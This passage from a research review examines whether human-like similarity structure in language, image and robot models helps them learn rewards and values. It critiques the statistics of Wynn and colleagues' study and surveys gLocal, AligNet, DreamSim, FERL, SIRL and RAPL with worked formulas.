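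The evidence that human-like models also learn more safely is weaker. In the learning phase, the correlation with average reward was 0.36 for morality and only 0.075 for honesty. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like kernels chose bad actions slightly more often. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the same learners chose far fewer of the worst actions. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the safety claim depend on how one counts harm.

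### Twenty models or two thousand runs?

There are 2,000 runs per value, 100 for each of the 20 models. These runs show how well each kernel performs, but the sample for judging whether other language models would follow the same pattern is 20, because each model counts as one observation.

Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for nearly all their correlations, including one of 0.131 for social status in the learning phase. With 20 observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.76 for a p-value that low, and 0.131 would have a p-value of nearly 0.6. They therefore seem to have counted each run as a separate observation when calculating most of the p-values. Yet they also describe the correlation for difficulty, −0.241, as not statistically significant, which is correct for 20 observations but not for 2,000.

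If 0.631 were the correlation among 20 independent models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.84. The relationship for morality would probably still be real, but its strength would be very uncertain. A correlation between the models' average scores might well be higher than the published one, because averaging reduces the noise of single runs. But the models aren't independent, since thirteen come from one software library and fall into four families, whose members often have similar alignment. For example, the four models in one family all score between 0.203 and 0.230.

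Counting each run separately also complicates the comparison between the columns. A model's alignment over all pairs is the same in each of its 100 runs, but its alignment on the seen–unseen pairs changes with each division of the actions. The second measure can therefore reflect how hard each division is, which may explain part of its advantage.

The ten values don't provide ten independent tests either, because they share the same actions and kernels. Testing more models would help most. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* compares 77 open models with human similarity judgments, but it relates this similarity alignment to standard benchmarks, not to value learning.

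### Does human similarity itself help?

Models with more human-like similarity structure may learn human values better because they are more capable in general. GPT-4 differs from Doc2Vec in many ways besides its alignment score, and the correlations don't adjust for general ability. Experiments that change the kernel directly are therefore more informative.

In a simulation, Wynn and colleagues gave 50 imaginary actions random morality scores, built a similarity kernel from the scores, and then corrupted it to varying degrees. Less corrupted kernels led to higher rewards, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.75 for three learning methods. Badly corrupted kernels did worse than a learner with no information about similarity. But "human-like" similarity here means similarity in morality, so the kernel already encodes the values to be learned, and the result doesn't show that general similarity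 judgments help.

Another experiment mixed increasing amounts of the real human similarities into each language model's matrix, and every model improved. This is the best evidence in the paper that the relationship is causal, because it compares versions of the same model. It does not show which part of the human judgments helped. People probably consider morality when they rate the similarity of theft and fare-dodging, and adding that information would help even if the rest of the human structure were useless.

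The text-length control replaced the human kernel with one based on the number of characters in each description. Wynn and colleagues also made length itself a reward to be learned. These are some of the average rewards, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Reward to learn | Kernel | Seen actions | Unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human similarity | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Morality | Text length | 44.1 | 51.6 |
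| Difficulty | Human similarity | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Difficulty | Text length | 58.5 | 42.6 |
| Text length | Human similarity | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

The human kernel was much better for learning about morality. The length kernel was better for learning about length on seen actions, but slightly worse on unseen ones. Wynn and colleagues attribute the worse result to a few unlucky splits of the actions, and report that the length kernel usually matched or beat the human kernel in further runs.

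The length kernel scored 44.1 for morality, even though the learner had 1,000 rounds of feedback on only 25 actions. The learner made 594 bad choices with this kernel, compared with 38 with the human kernel. The length kernel always gives the same prediction for two descriptions of the same length, so the learner can't distinguish between them however much feedback it gets.

In the difficulty rows, human similarities predicted difficulty far better than text length did, which casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. Wynn and colleagues suspect that alignment didn't help with difficulty because people differ in what they find hard, so shared human similarities are little help in predicting it. The negative correlation may instead come from the particular 20 models, which could agree with people mostly in ways that don't matter for difficulty.

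Embedding models may also mix up kinds of goodness that people distinguish. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built a direction for moral goodness and another for grammatical correctness in one of OpenAI's embedding models, and found a correlation of 0.58 between them. A Gemini embedding model gave similar results. A learner with a kernel built from such embeddings might treat a clumsily written description as evidence of a bad action. Wynn and colleagues' experiment would be unlikely to reveal this, because nearly all of its descriptions are short, grammatical commands.

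### Language models near the ceiling

Wynn and colleagues also tested nine chat models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, on a text version of the same game. Each prompt listed the actions and rewards revealed so far and asked the model to choose the next action. The correlation between alignment and average reward was only 0.1, and the correlation between alignment and bad choices was −0.16.

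The reported p-value of 0.013 for the correlation of 0.1 again implies several hundred observations, not nine. Most of the models made less than one bad choice on average and the worst made about three, which left little room for a stronger relationship. These models had already learned from their training which actions people approve of, so they hardly needed the feedback. Current models would probably make at least as few bad choices, so repeating this version of the experiment would require harder cases.

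High scores on familiar cases may not carry over to such a test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that four language models reproduced human moral ratings of 30 known scenarios, but agreed with people less when small changes in wording altered the meaning. For instance, people rated campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning to free wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two as equally moral. ETHICS has been public for years, so the chat models may have been trained on the situations behind the actions that Wynn and colleagues used.

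Models can also make human-like judgments on different grounds. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five language models broadly matched people's judgments of whistleblowers, but the models attributed more helpful and less hostile motives to the whistleblowers than people did.

### Few-shot learning and the U-shaped curve

Two of the three researchers had earlier studied the more general question of whether human-like similarity helps a model learn from a handful of examples (few-shot learning). Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, describe teaching as communication over a noisy channel. A teacher wants to convey where a new object belongs but can only answer questions of the form "Is it closer to a cat than to a sofa?" The student interprets each answer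 using its own representation, in which a fraction ε of such comparisons have the opposite answer.

Each answer then carries

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/C:

| Comparisons on which teacher and student differ | Information per answer (bits) | Answers needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
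| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The table is symmetric because a student who is wrong 90% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which very high and very low alignment are both better than middling alignment. However, the student has to know that its comparisons are mostly reversed, and ordinary training doesn't give a network this information.

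Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They fitted small classifiers to each network's features with between 1 and 80 examples per category. The five most aligned networks learned best from few examples, and the five least aligned did better than five with average alignment. The groups ranked in the same order on unusual images. For example, when the groups were chosen by one of the alignment measures, the most aligned networks correctly classified 60% of the photographs that most image networks misclassify, compared with 31% for the least aligned and 10% for those with average alignment.

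These group averages don't adjust for the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs, which had a correlation of 0.81 with their accuracy on the difficult ones. A separate analysis did adjust for it, and the squared distance from average alignment still correlated with performance on unusual images, but only at 0.11 to 0.24. Sucholutsky and Griffiths estimate that alignment accounts for about 20% of the variance in how well networks learn from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had compared.

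The data support a curve more clearly than they support the theory's explanation of it. The statistical test measures distance from the average alignment of the 491 networks, but the theory puts the curve's low point at 50% agreement on comparisons, which may not be the same as that average. Most of the least aligned group could also come from a single family. All four BEiT networks in the study combined very low alignment with strong few-shot learning. They may have good features that similarity scores fail to capture, as the model that kept only harm did in the four-action example, without having reversed anyone's comparisons.

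The low end of the curve therefore gives reward designers a reason not to reject a model for its low score, but little reason to seek out low-scoring models. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) provides more direct evidence about the high end. Retraining image encoders to match human similarity structure improved learning from one or ten examples per category on most of the eight datasets.

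### Later tests

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, controlled alignment directly instead of comparing existing models. They gave a machine teacher and a human student a set of items on a grid, arranged differently for each. The teacher revealed one labelled example per category, and the student had to label the rest. The researchers varied how different the arrangements were and how many of the teacher's labels were wrong.

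Across 480 participants, students generally learned more from teachers whose arrangement resembled their own. A teacher with an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8 was about as useful as a perfectly accurate one with an alignment of 0.3. In simulations, higher alignment was always better for a given error rate, as long as that rate wasn't too high, so there was no sign of a U-shaped relationship. The pattern was less clear for people when each category filled a column of the grid, apparently because they didn't expect categories to have that shape. People were also the students in this experiment, whereas in reward learning they are the teachers.

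Alignment between two representations can stop helping when one contains information that the other lacks. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) studied alignment between models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. Alignment predicted performance well when both kinds of data contained the same information. As the share of information found in only one kind grew, the relationship weakened and largely disappeared, and at one intermediate level the less aligned models performed better. Similarly, a reward model that encodes a medical fact its users don't know may need to distinguish between answers that look alike to them.

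No direct replication of Wynn and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained four open language models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' behaviour on other values. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and used 49 for training and 66 for testing, in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. Their score is the share of the remaining gap to 100% that training closes. If a model followed honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on fairness and 80% afterwards, the score is 0.5.

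The researchers then tried to predict these scores from the similarity between values. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activations on responses that support or oppose each value, and reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because a similarity score is the same in both directions, while training on fairness may affect honesty more than training on honesty affects fairness.

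This partly agrees with the kernel argument, because what a model learns about one value spreads to others according to the model's own similarities. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare those similarities with human ones, so they can't say whether a more human-like model would generalize better. They also trained the models' behaviour directly, without fitting a separate reward model.

A second experiment avoids the problem of counting runs as models because each of its 64 observations is a separately trained model, although all 64 started from the same language model. Liu and colleagues trained each one on a different set of six values. They then inserted a message that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on values with more similar internal representations resisted the message better, with a correlation of 0.43. The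 similarity of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12 with resistance, which is not statistically significant.

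## Does training an image encoder on human judgments improve the rewards learned from it?

Training an image encoder on human judgments usually helps it learn new categories from few examples. There is much less evidence that this training improves learned rewards. In the closest test so far, two of three training methods made the rewards more accurate on average, but none consistently made the predicted choices more like people's.

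Comparing an encoder before and after retraining avoids a weakness of Wynn and colleagues' main comparison, which was between entirely different models. The two versions of the encoder differ only in what the retraining changed, although that can include more than how closely its representations match people's.

### A linear map fitted to human choices

The simplest method leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms its features. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) gave each feature a weight and fitted the weights to people's similarity judgments. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) fitted a full matrix W, which can also mix features, to the odd-one-out choices from THINGS.

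Fitting W to the choices alone damaged the features. The choices mostly concern broad differences, such as animals versus tools, so nothing stops W from scrambling the differences between breeds of dog. Only 12.2% of photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. The researchers' remedy, called gLocal, minimizes

(1 − α)·L_global + α·L_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is large when the transformed features give people's choices a low probability. L_local compares each photograph's similarities to other photographs before and after the transformation, and penalizes changes among close neighbours most. The last term pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix I, which would leave all relative similarities unchanged. With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. These are the results for a large version of CLIP, the encoder trained to match images with captions:

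| Measure | Original features | Fitted to choices alone | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human odd-one-out choices matched | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Average accuracy with five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Average score for detecting unusual images | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The two transformed versions match people's choices almost equally well, but their accuracy with five examples per class differs by 22 points. An experimenter who looked only at the first row could not tell which one to use.

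Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the map to choices that deliberately contradicted the human ones. This either changed nothing or made the features much worse, so the benefit depends on what people chose, not just on further fitting. Encoders trained on ImageNet's category labels gained little from gLocal except when learning very broad categories. The researchers suspect that these encoders lack some of the concepts people use to organize objects, and a linear map can't add missing concepts.

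### What the map changes for a reward head

If the map W is invertible, a refitted linear reward head can undo it, but W can still change which reward the head learns from a small amount of data.

Suppose an encoder has one feature for grass, which is 0 or 1, and one for animals, which is 0 or 0.1. The training data are an animal on grass, with a reward of 1, and a tool on pavement, with a reward of 0. Many combinations of weights fit this difference in reward, and regularized training yields the one with the smallest weights. Those weights attribute 0.99 of the difference to grass and 0.01 to the animal. If a map first multiplies the animal feature by 30, training on the same two labels attributes 0.9 to the animal and 0.1 to grass.

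Training the encoder on human judgments helps if the designers want to reward animals, but does just as much harm if they want to reward grass. With enough varied examples, such as animals on pavement, both heads would learn the right reward. Human-like features should therefore matter most when labels are scarce and the reward follows distinctions that people find prominent.

### Retraining the encoder itself

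Other methods change the encoder's own weights. DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses NIGHTS, a dataset of 20,000 items. Each item has a reference image and two variations, and people judged which variation looks more like the reference. The three images share roughly the same subject but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or the number of objects (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*). The training penalty is max(0, 0.05 − Δ), where Δ is how much closer the encoder places the reference to the variation people chose than to the other one, so an item has no effect on training when Δ is at least 0.05.

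Harmonization, from Fel and colleagues (2022), uses human judgments of which image features are important rather than how similar images are. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes it as training a network on these judgments as well as its ordinary task. The added training penalizes the network when the regions that influence its answer differ from those people marked.

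*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, published in *Nature* in November 2025, addresses the small number of images in THINGS. Its method, AligNet, trains a teacher on the human data and uses it to label many more images:

1. Estimate how divided people would be over each THINGS triplet, for example 70%, 20% and 10% for the three possible pairs.
2. Fit a linear map to the features of SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, so that its probabilities match these estimates. This is the teacher. It matches 61.7% of human choices, up from 44.2%, against a ceiling of about 67%.
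3. Use the teacher's features to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs into 500 clusters.
4. Draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for the three pairs.
5. Train other encoders, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving their weights far from the original values.

The researchers tested the original and retrained encoders on new judgments from 473 people. When the three images came from broadly different categories, the original encoders matched between 36% and 57% of the majority's choices, and the retrained ones matched between 66% and 69%. When all three came from the same category, most of the original encoders matched between 46% and 58%, and the retrained ones between 59% and 63%. The gain within a category is smaller but more relevant to rewards that depend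 on differences between similar outcomes. It also surprised the researchers, because the THINGS choices mostly concern broad categories.

Retraining also made the encoders' uncertainty more human-like, which is relevant to reward models because they also need to distinguish close choices from obvious ones. For triplets from different categories, the correlation between an encoder's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

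### Few examples and unfamiliar subclasses

The *Nature* paper then tested the features on ordinary recognition tasks, with a linear classifier on top of the encoder. With one labelled example per class, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of encoder and dataset. One of the largest gains was for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, whose accuracy on a dataset of pets rose 2.7-fold.

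Another test, BREEDS, groups ImageNet's classes into broad categories and uses different subclasses for training and testing. A classifier might learn "animal" from dogs and birds and then have to recognize lizards as animals. AligNet improved every type of encoder on all four BREEDS datasets. Among the one-shot and BREEDS results that the paper highlights for an ImageNet classifier, the largest relative gain in accuracy was 123%. GLocal had also raised CLIP's accuracy with five examples from 65.3% to 71.9% on the BREEDS dataset with 13 broad categories.

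Accuracy improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify. These gains were comparable to those from methods designed for robustness.

The BREEDS results only partly test performance in new situations. BREEDS and the AligNet triplets both come from ImageNet, so the test subclasses were new to the classifier but not to the retrained encoder. The students also learned from SigLIP, which had been trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so some of their improvement may come from SigLIP's general knowledge rather than the human judgments added to it. ImageNet-A is better evidence of robustness, but all of these tests measure recognition, and none involves a reward.

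### Learning a reward over 60 trials

In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people and networks learn the same rewards. On each of 60 trials, a participant saw two photographs from THINGS, picked one, and then saw what each was worth, from 0 to 100. The value depended on how metallic the object was for some participants, how food-related it was for others, and how animal-related it was for the rest. No photograph appeared twice, so participants could not rely on remembering earlier ones. The researchers excluded 17 people with an accuracy below 50% and analyzed the remaining 82.

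For each of 86 networks, the researchers froze the features and fitted a linear reward model to the rewards revealed so far, refitting it before every trial. The method favours small weights, so the scale of the features matters, as it did with the animal and the grass. They then used the difference between the two estimated rewards to predict the participant's choice:

P(person picks the right-hand image) = σ(β(r_right − r_left))

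This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a sensitivity β that can differ between people. The score for fit is

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

where L is the total logarithmic penalty for the choices that people made. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 70% would score 0.49.

The six networks that best predicted people's choices were all versions of CLIP. These six and one large ImageNet classifier predicted the choices better than a reward model that used the true features behind the rewards. People apparently judged how metallic or food-related an object was slightly differently from the official values, and CLIP's features captured part of that difference. In some examples, people and all the CLIP models chose the same wrong image.

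### Better choices or more human choices?

This experiment can distinguish a learned reward that is accurate from one that makes human-like errors. Suppose a person picks the more valuable of two images in 75 of 100 trials. Reward model A is right in 90 trials, and its ten errors fall where the person was right. Reward model B is right in 75 trials and shares 20 of the person's 25 errors. Shared errors count as agreement because both observers picked the same wrong image, so A agrees with the person in 65 trials and B in 90. B is therefore the better model of the person, even though A learned the reward more accurately.

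Demircan and colleagues compared encoders trained with gLocal, Harmonization and DreamSim with the same architectures without that training:

| Method | Accuracy in the tasks | Fit to people's choices | CKA with the task's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| gLocal | Higher on average | Better for only some encoders | Higher for most |
| Harmonization | Higher on average | Better for only some encoders | Lower |
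| DreamSim | No average improvement | Worse | Lower |

The first two methods are modestly better at picking valuable images, but none of the methods reliably generalizes as a person would. Generalizing like a person can matter to a designer when there are no correct answers to check against, as with tact. Even then, the designer would want people's considered judgments, not the mistakes they make in the first few trials of an unfamiliar game. The test also covers only choices between two images, so it doesn't show how a policy trained against these rewards would behave.

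The gLocal result is partly circular. The rewards came from an embedding that Hebart and colleagues built from odd-one-out judgments of THINGS images, and gLocal was designed to fit such judgments. Its gain in accuracy may therefore not extend to rewards from another source, as Demircan and colleagues acknowledge. Its failure to consistently improve predictions of people's choices is a more serious weakness because it had this advantage.

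The choice of properties also favored human-like encoders, because metallic, food-related and animal-related are the three most prominent dimensions of the human embedding. Rewards based on less prominent properties, such as whether a mug has a crack, might give a different result.

### Similarity with the task's features

Networks that had higher CKA with the embedding that generated the rewards tended to fit people better (rank correlation 0.67). This result pools the reward task with a similar one in which 91 people sorted images into two categories. It was the strongest relationship the researchers examined, ahead of those for the number of training images (0.52) and model size (0.48).

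The relationship reversed in a more controlled comparison. Mu and colleagues had trained networks of several sizes on the same dataset of captioned photographs, using either CLIP's method or SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognize altered copies of the same image. At every size, the SimCLR network had higher CKA with the task's features, but the CLIP network predicted people's choices better and was more accurate on the tasks. The correlation of 0.67 may therefore reflect other differences between the networks, such as the amount of training data.

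CKA also compares the whole embedding, while each participant's reward depended on only one of its dimensions. The controlled comparison is also imperfect, because CLIP learned from the captions as well as the images, and SimCLR never used the captions.

Fit to people in these tasks also had very different relationships with other measures of human-likeness:

| Other measure | Correlation with fit to people |
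|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out choices, after fitting a linear map | 0.61 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices, original features | 0.54 |
| A separate set of similarity ratings | 0.35 |
| NIGHTS, the data behind DreamSim | None found |
| ClickMe, the data behind Harmonization | −0.48 |

The first two rows benefit from the shared images and judgments. The last row covers only networks trained on ImageNet labels, because the ClickMe measure requires an ImageNet classifier. Its negative sign is still notable, because training encoders on ClickMe, as Harmonization does, raised their average accuracy in the tasks. A network's score on one kind of human judgment evidently can't substitute for its score on another.

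### Different judgments help different tasks

Sundaram and colleagues retrained encoders on NIGHTS and tested them on a wide range of visual tasks. The encoders clearly improved at counting, where error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons, and at finding photographs of the same item of clothing, where CLIP's first-attempt success rose from 4.6% to 8.6%. Many NIGHTS triplets contain different numbers of objects, which may explain the better counting.

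The results were more mixed for tasks that assign a label or a distance to each part of an image. Retraining improved 16 of 20 measurements for outlining objects and 27 of 36 for estimating depth. Most of this advantage came from DINO, which improved on 27 of its 28 measurements across the two tasks. Its successor, DINOv2, improved on only 16 of 28.

Training on NIGHTS lowered accuracy on standard classification of natural images. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that it teaches an encoder to treat similar-looking images as alike, which makes it harder to tell apart similar birds of different species. AligNet, by contrast, uses human data from THINGS and mostly improved classification.

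To compare several datasets directly, the researchers retrained encoders on 13,900 triplets from each. THINGS triplets made the encoders worse at counting and clothing retrieval, while triplets of slightly distorted image patches had little effect. The researchers attribute the damage from THINGS to its focus on broad categories, but their training had no equivalent of gLocal's term for preserving local structure. Training CLIP on THINGS without that term had also greatly reduced its few-shot accuracy, so the training method may have caused as much of the damage as the judgments did.

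The choice of judgments therefore depends on what the reward is about. A robot that must keep a mug away from a laptop needs information about layout, which NIGHTS emphasizes, while one that must sort food and tools into separate boxes needs the categories that dominate THINGS. Neither dataset includes people's judgments about what would make an outcome good or bad.

### Features that people can recognize

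Human-like similarity might also help people check a reward by making the features behind it easier to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six image encoders and tested how well people understood them. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where it would be active in a new image or described it in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

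On the clicking task, where chance is 50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier scored 86. Newer general-purpose encoders of the same size scored lower, with 80 for CLIP and 71 for both DINOv2 and SigLIP. People therefore found this CLIP model's features harder to locate than the classifier's, even though versions of CLIP best predicted people's choices in Demircan and colleagues' tasks. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which were among the least interpretable.

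Accuracy on standard vision tasks did not significantly predict interpretability. Interpretability did correlate with agreement with people on broad similarity in THINGS (0.84 for the clicking task), but its correlation with agreement on fine visual similarity in NIGHTS was not statistically significant (−0.41). Features confined to a small part of the image were also easier to understand.

Six encoders are too few to settle the question, especially since Colin and colleagues report more than two dozen correlations. The result for broad similarity was significant with THINGS but not with the *Nature* paper's data. The study also compares only existing encoders, none of them retrained on human judgments. Repeating the clicking task on the AligNet students before and after retraining would show whether retraining makes features easier for people to recognize.

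## Do robots given human-aligned features learn rewards that hold in new situations?

Robots whose features come from human feedback usually learn more accurate rewards in simulation, and some of these rewards still work on a different robot. Evidence from real people is more limited, and most tests use the same features or preference that the feedback taught. Unlike Demircan and colleagues' experiments on choices between two images, several of the robot experiments also test how a robot behaves under the learned reward.

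### Teaching a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduces FERL, a method that lets a person teach a robot arm one new feature at a time. The arm starts with a few features and a linear reward. When someone pushes it off its path, the robot checks whether any weighting of its features would explain the push. If none does, it requests feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.

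A small neural network φ then learns the feature from pairs of positions. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to a feature instead of a reward:

P(s ranks above s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

Training minimizes −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)] over all pairs. The label y is 1 if s comes before s′ in the same trace, and 0.5 if both are starting points or both are end points, since two such points should have equal values. A few traces can be enough because each one gives many pairs. Ten traces of 31 positions give 4,650 ordered pairs (465 per trace), plus 90 pairs of starting or end points.

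The robot then returns to the original push and updates its weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ))

Here τ is the planned path, τ_H is the path after the push, Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the step size. The weights act as penalties. If closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 on the planned path and 2 on the path after the push, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight on closeness by 0.4.

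In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, an expert taught six features to a real robot arm, with 20 to 40 traces available for each. The researchers compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and distance from the laptop. In one test, they moved the laptop to a place not used in training. They single out only one feature as a poor match, a penalty for passing over or between two objects, so the laptop feature apparently still matched the true one after the move.

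In the reward tests, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The baseline was a deep network that learned the reward from demonstrations of the whole task. FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than the baseline's at every amount of data, and the paths planned with them scored better. These tests covered new arm positions and routes, but none of them used the moved-laptop feature, so they don't show whether the complete reward would still be accurate after the laptop moved.

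The researchers also chose FERL's inputs to avoid spurious correlations. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly because the two were correlated, so they used only positions for some features and only orientations for others. To do the same in a home, someone would have to know which inputs to leave out.

### When people teach every feature

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features had errors much closer to those of expert-taught features than to those of untrained networks. With one user-taught feature added to the robot's known ones, FERL still learned better rewards than the baseline, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the new feature's weight.

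*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) removed the known features, so the robot had to learn all of them from traces. The true reward depended on one, two or three features. With expert traces, FERL again learned more accurate rewards than the baseline. It used up to 10 traces per feature and 1 to 3 demonstrations, while the baseline used 10 to 30 demonstrations.

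With the twelve users' features, the advantage was no longer reliable. The baseline again had better data, and several participants had found it frustrating to move the arm with a mouse. But the result also shows that learned features accurate enough to fill in for one missing feature can be too noisy when the whole reward depends on them, because their errors can add up. In the earlier test, the known features were exact.

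### Asking which movements are alike

FERL requires people to know which feature is missing and how to demonstrate it. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, instead showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning) trains an encoder φ to place those two close together. The distance between movements is d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖², and the triplet loss is

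L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where A is the anchor, P is the movement similar to it, N is the dissimilar one and α is a margin. Neither of the two similar movements is a natural anchor, so SIRL adds up the loss with each in that role. Suppose the similar pair is 0.4 apart, the odd one out is 0.9 from one of them and 0.6 from the other, and the margin is 0.3. The loss is zero with the first as the anchor and 0.1 with the second, so training will push the second further from the odd one out.

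The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a new network on top of it to learn the reward from ordinary preference comparisons.

Bobu and colleagues simulated a small grid world and a robot arm, with each arm movement represented by 2,037 numbers. A simulated person judged similarity by four features. For the arm, these were height above the table, whether the hand was upright, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. The test rewards were 20 random combinations of the four features. The main baselines trained an encoder on the same number of preference answers, either from one simulated person or from several with different rewards. Other baselines learned to reconstruct the movements without human input or kept random weights.

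With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's features predicted the four true features best, and its rewards ranked new pairs of movements most accurately. With only 100 answers, the arm's encoder was no better than a random one unless it had first learned to reconstruct movements. Encoders trained on preferences often did worse than random ones, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to features that merely correlated with the training preferences.

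Similarity answers have an advantage over preferences because a preference gives information only about the total reward. Two movements can have the same reward even though one is closer to the table and the other is closer to the laptop. Training an encoder on that reward does not push it to represent the two movements differently, but a later reward may depend on the difference.

The real-user study was smaller and had only two features, distance from the table and from the laptop. Ten people aged 20 to 28 each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. The researchers trained one encoder on everyone's similarity answers and a separate reward for each person. The only baseline was a random encoder. SIRL halved the error in predicting the two features. It also improved accuracy on each person's held-out preferences (p = 0.025), but by much less than in simulation.

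When the researchers left one person out of the encoder's training and then learned that person's reward, accuracy was almost unchanged (p = 0.043 against the random encoder). This suggests people can share an encoder. But the researchers had told every participant which two features mattered, so the test doesn't show whether strangers would agree without that instruction. Some participants also found it hard to weigh one feature against the other, and some judged the same movements differently from different viewpoints.

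### Comparing a robot's video with a preferred one

FERL and SIRL take lists of positions and angles as input. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to camera images. Its method, RAPL (representation-aligned preference-based learning), uses all the human feedback to train the encoder, then computes the reward with a fixed formula.

The person ranks three videos from best to worst. RAPL treats the best as an anchor that should be closer to the second-best than to the worst:

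P(i ≻ j ≻ k) = e^−d(i,j) / (e^−d(i,j) + e^−d(i,k))

The distance d comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video with those of another. If each video has T frames, each frame has a weight of 1/T. The cost c of matching two frames is the distance between their feature vectors, and the transport plan μ* specifies how much weight each pair of frames receives. The same calculation then provides the reward for frame t of a robot's video:

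r_t = −Σ c(φ(o_t), φ(o⁺_t′)) μ*_t,t′

The sum runs over the frames t′ of a preferred video o⁺. Suppose each video has two frames. The robot's first frame has a cost of 0.1 against the preferred video's first frame and 0.9 against its second. The robot's second frame has costs of 0.8 and 0.2. Matching the frames in order gives a total cost of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.15, while the opposite matching gives 0.85. Optimal transport uses the matching with the lower total cost, so the rewards are −0.05 and −0.10. If the robot's second frame shows it in a forbidden area, with a cost of 0.9 against both preferred frames, that frame's reward falls to −0.45.

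How well this reward works depends on the features. If they don't encode the forbidden area, the bad frame matches the preferred one just as well as a good frame would. The formula also doesn't use the order of the frames, so a video played backwards gets the same total reward. This could matter when individual images don't show whether the robot is lifting an object or lowering it.

### Simulated preferences and a different robot

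Tian and colleagues tested RAPL in a simple two-dimensional world and in a more realistic simulation of a robot arm. In one task, the robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden area. In another, it had to push two objects together rather than one at a time. The true reward for the second task was

r* = −max(d₁, d₂) − ‖p₁ − p₂‖

where d₁ and d₂ are the objects' distances from the goal and p₁ and p₂ are their positions. A simulated person used the true reward to rank 150 sets of three videos, and the researchers used the same reward to decide whether the robot had succeeded.

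The encoder was ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet, with a new linear layer that produced 32 features. The feedback changed only this layer, which, like gLocal's linear map, could not add distinctions that ResNet-18 lacked. ResNet-18 is small by current standards, so these results don't show how much the same feedback would improve a modern encoder.

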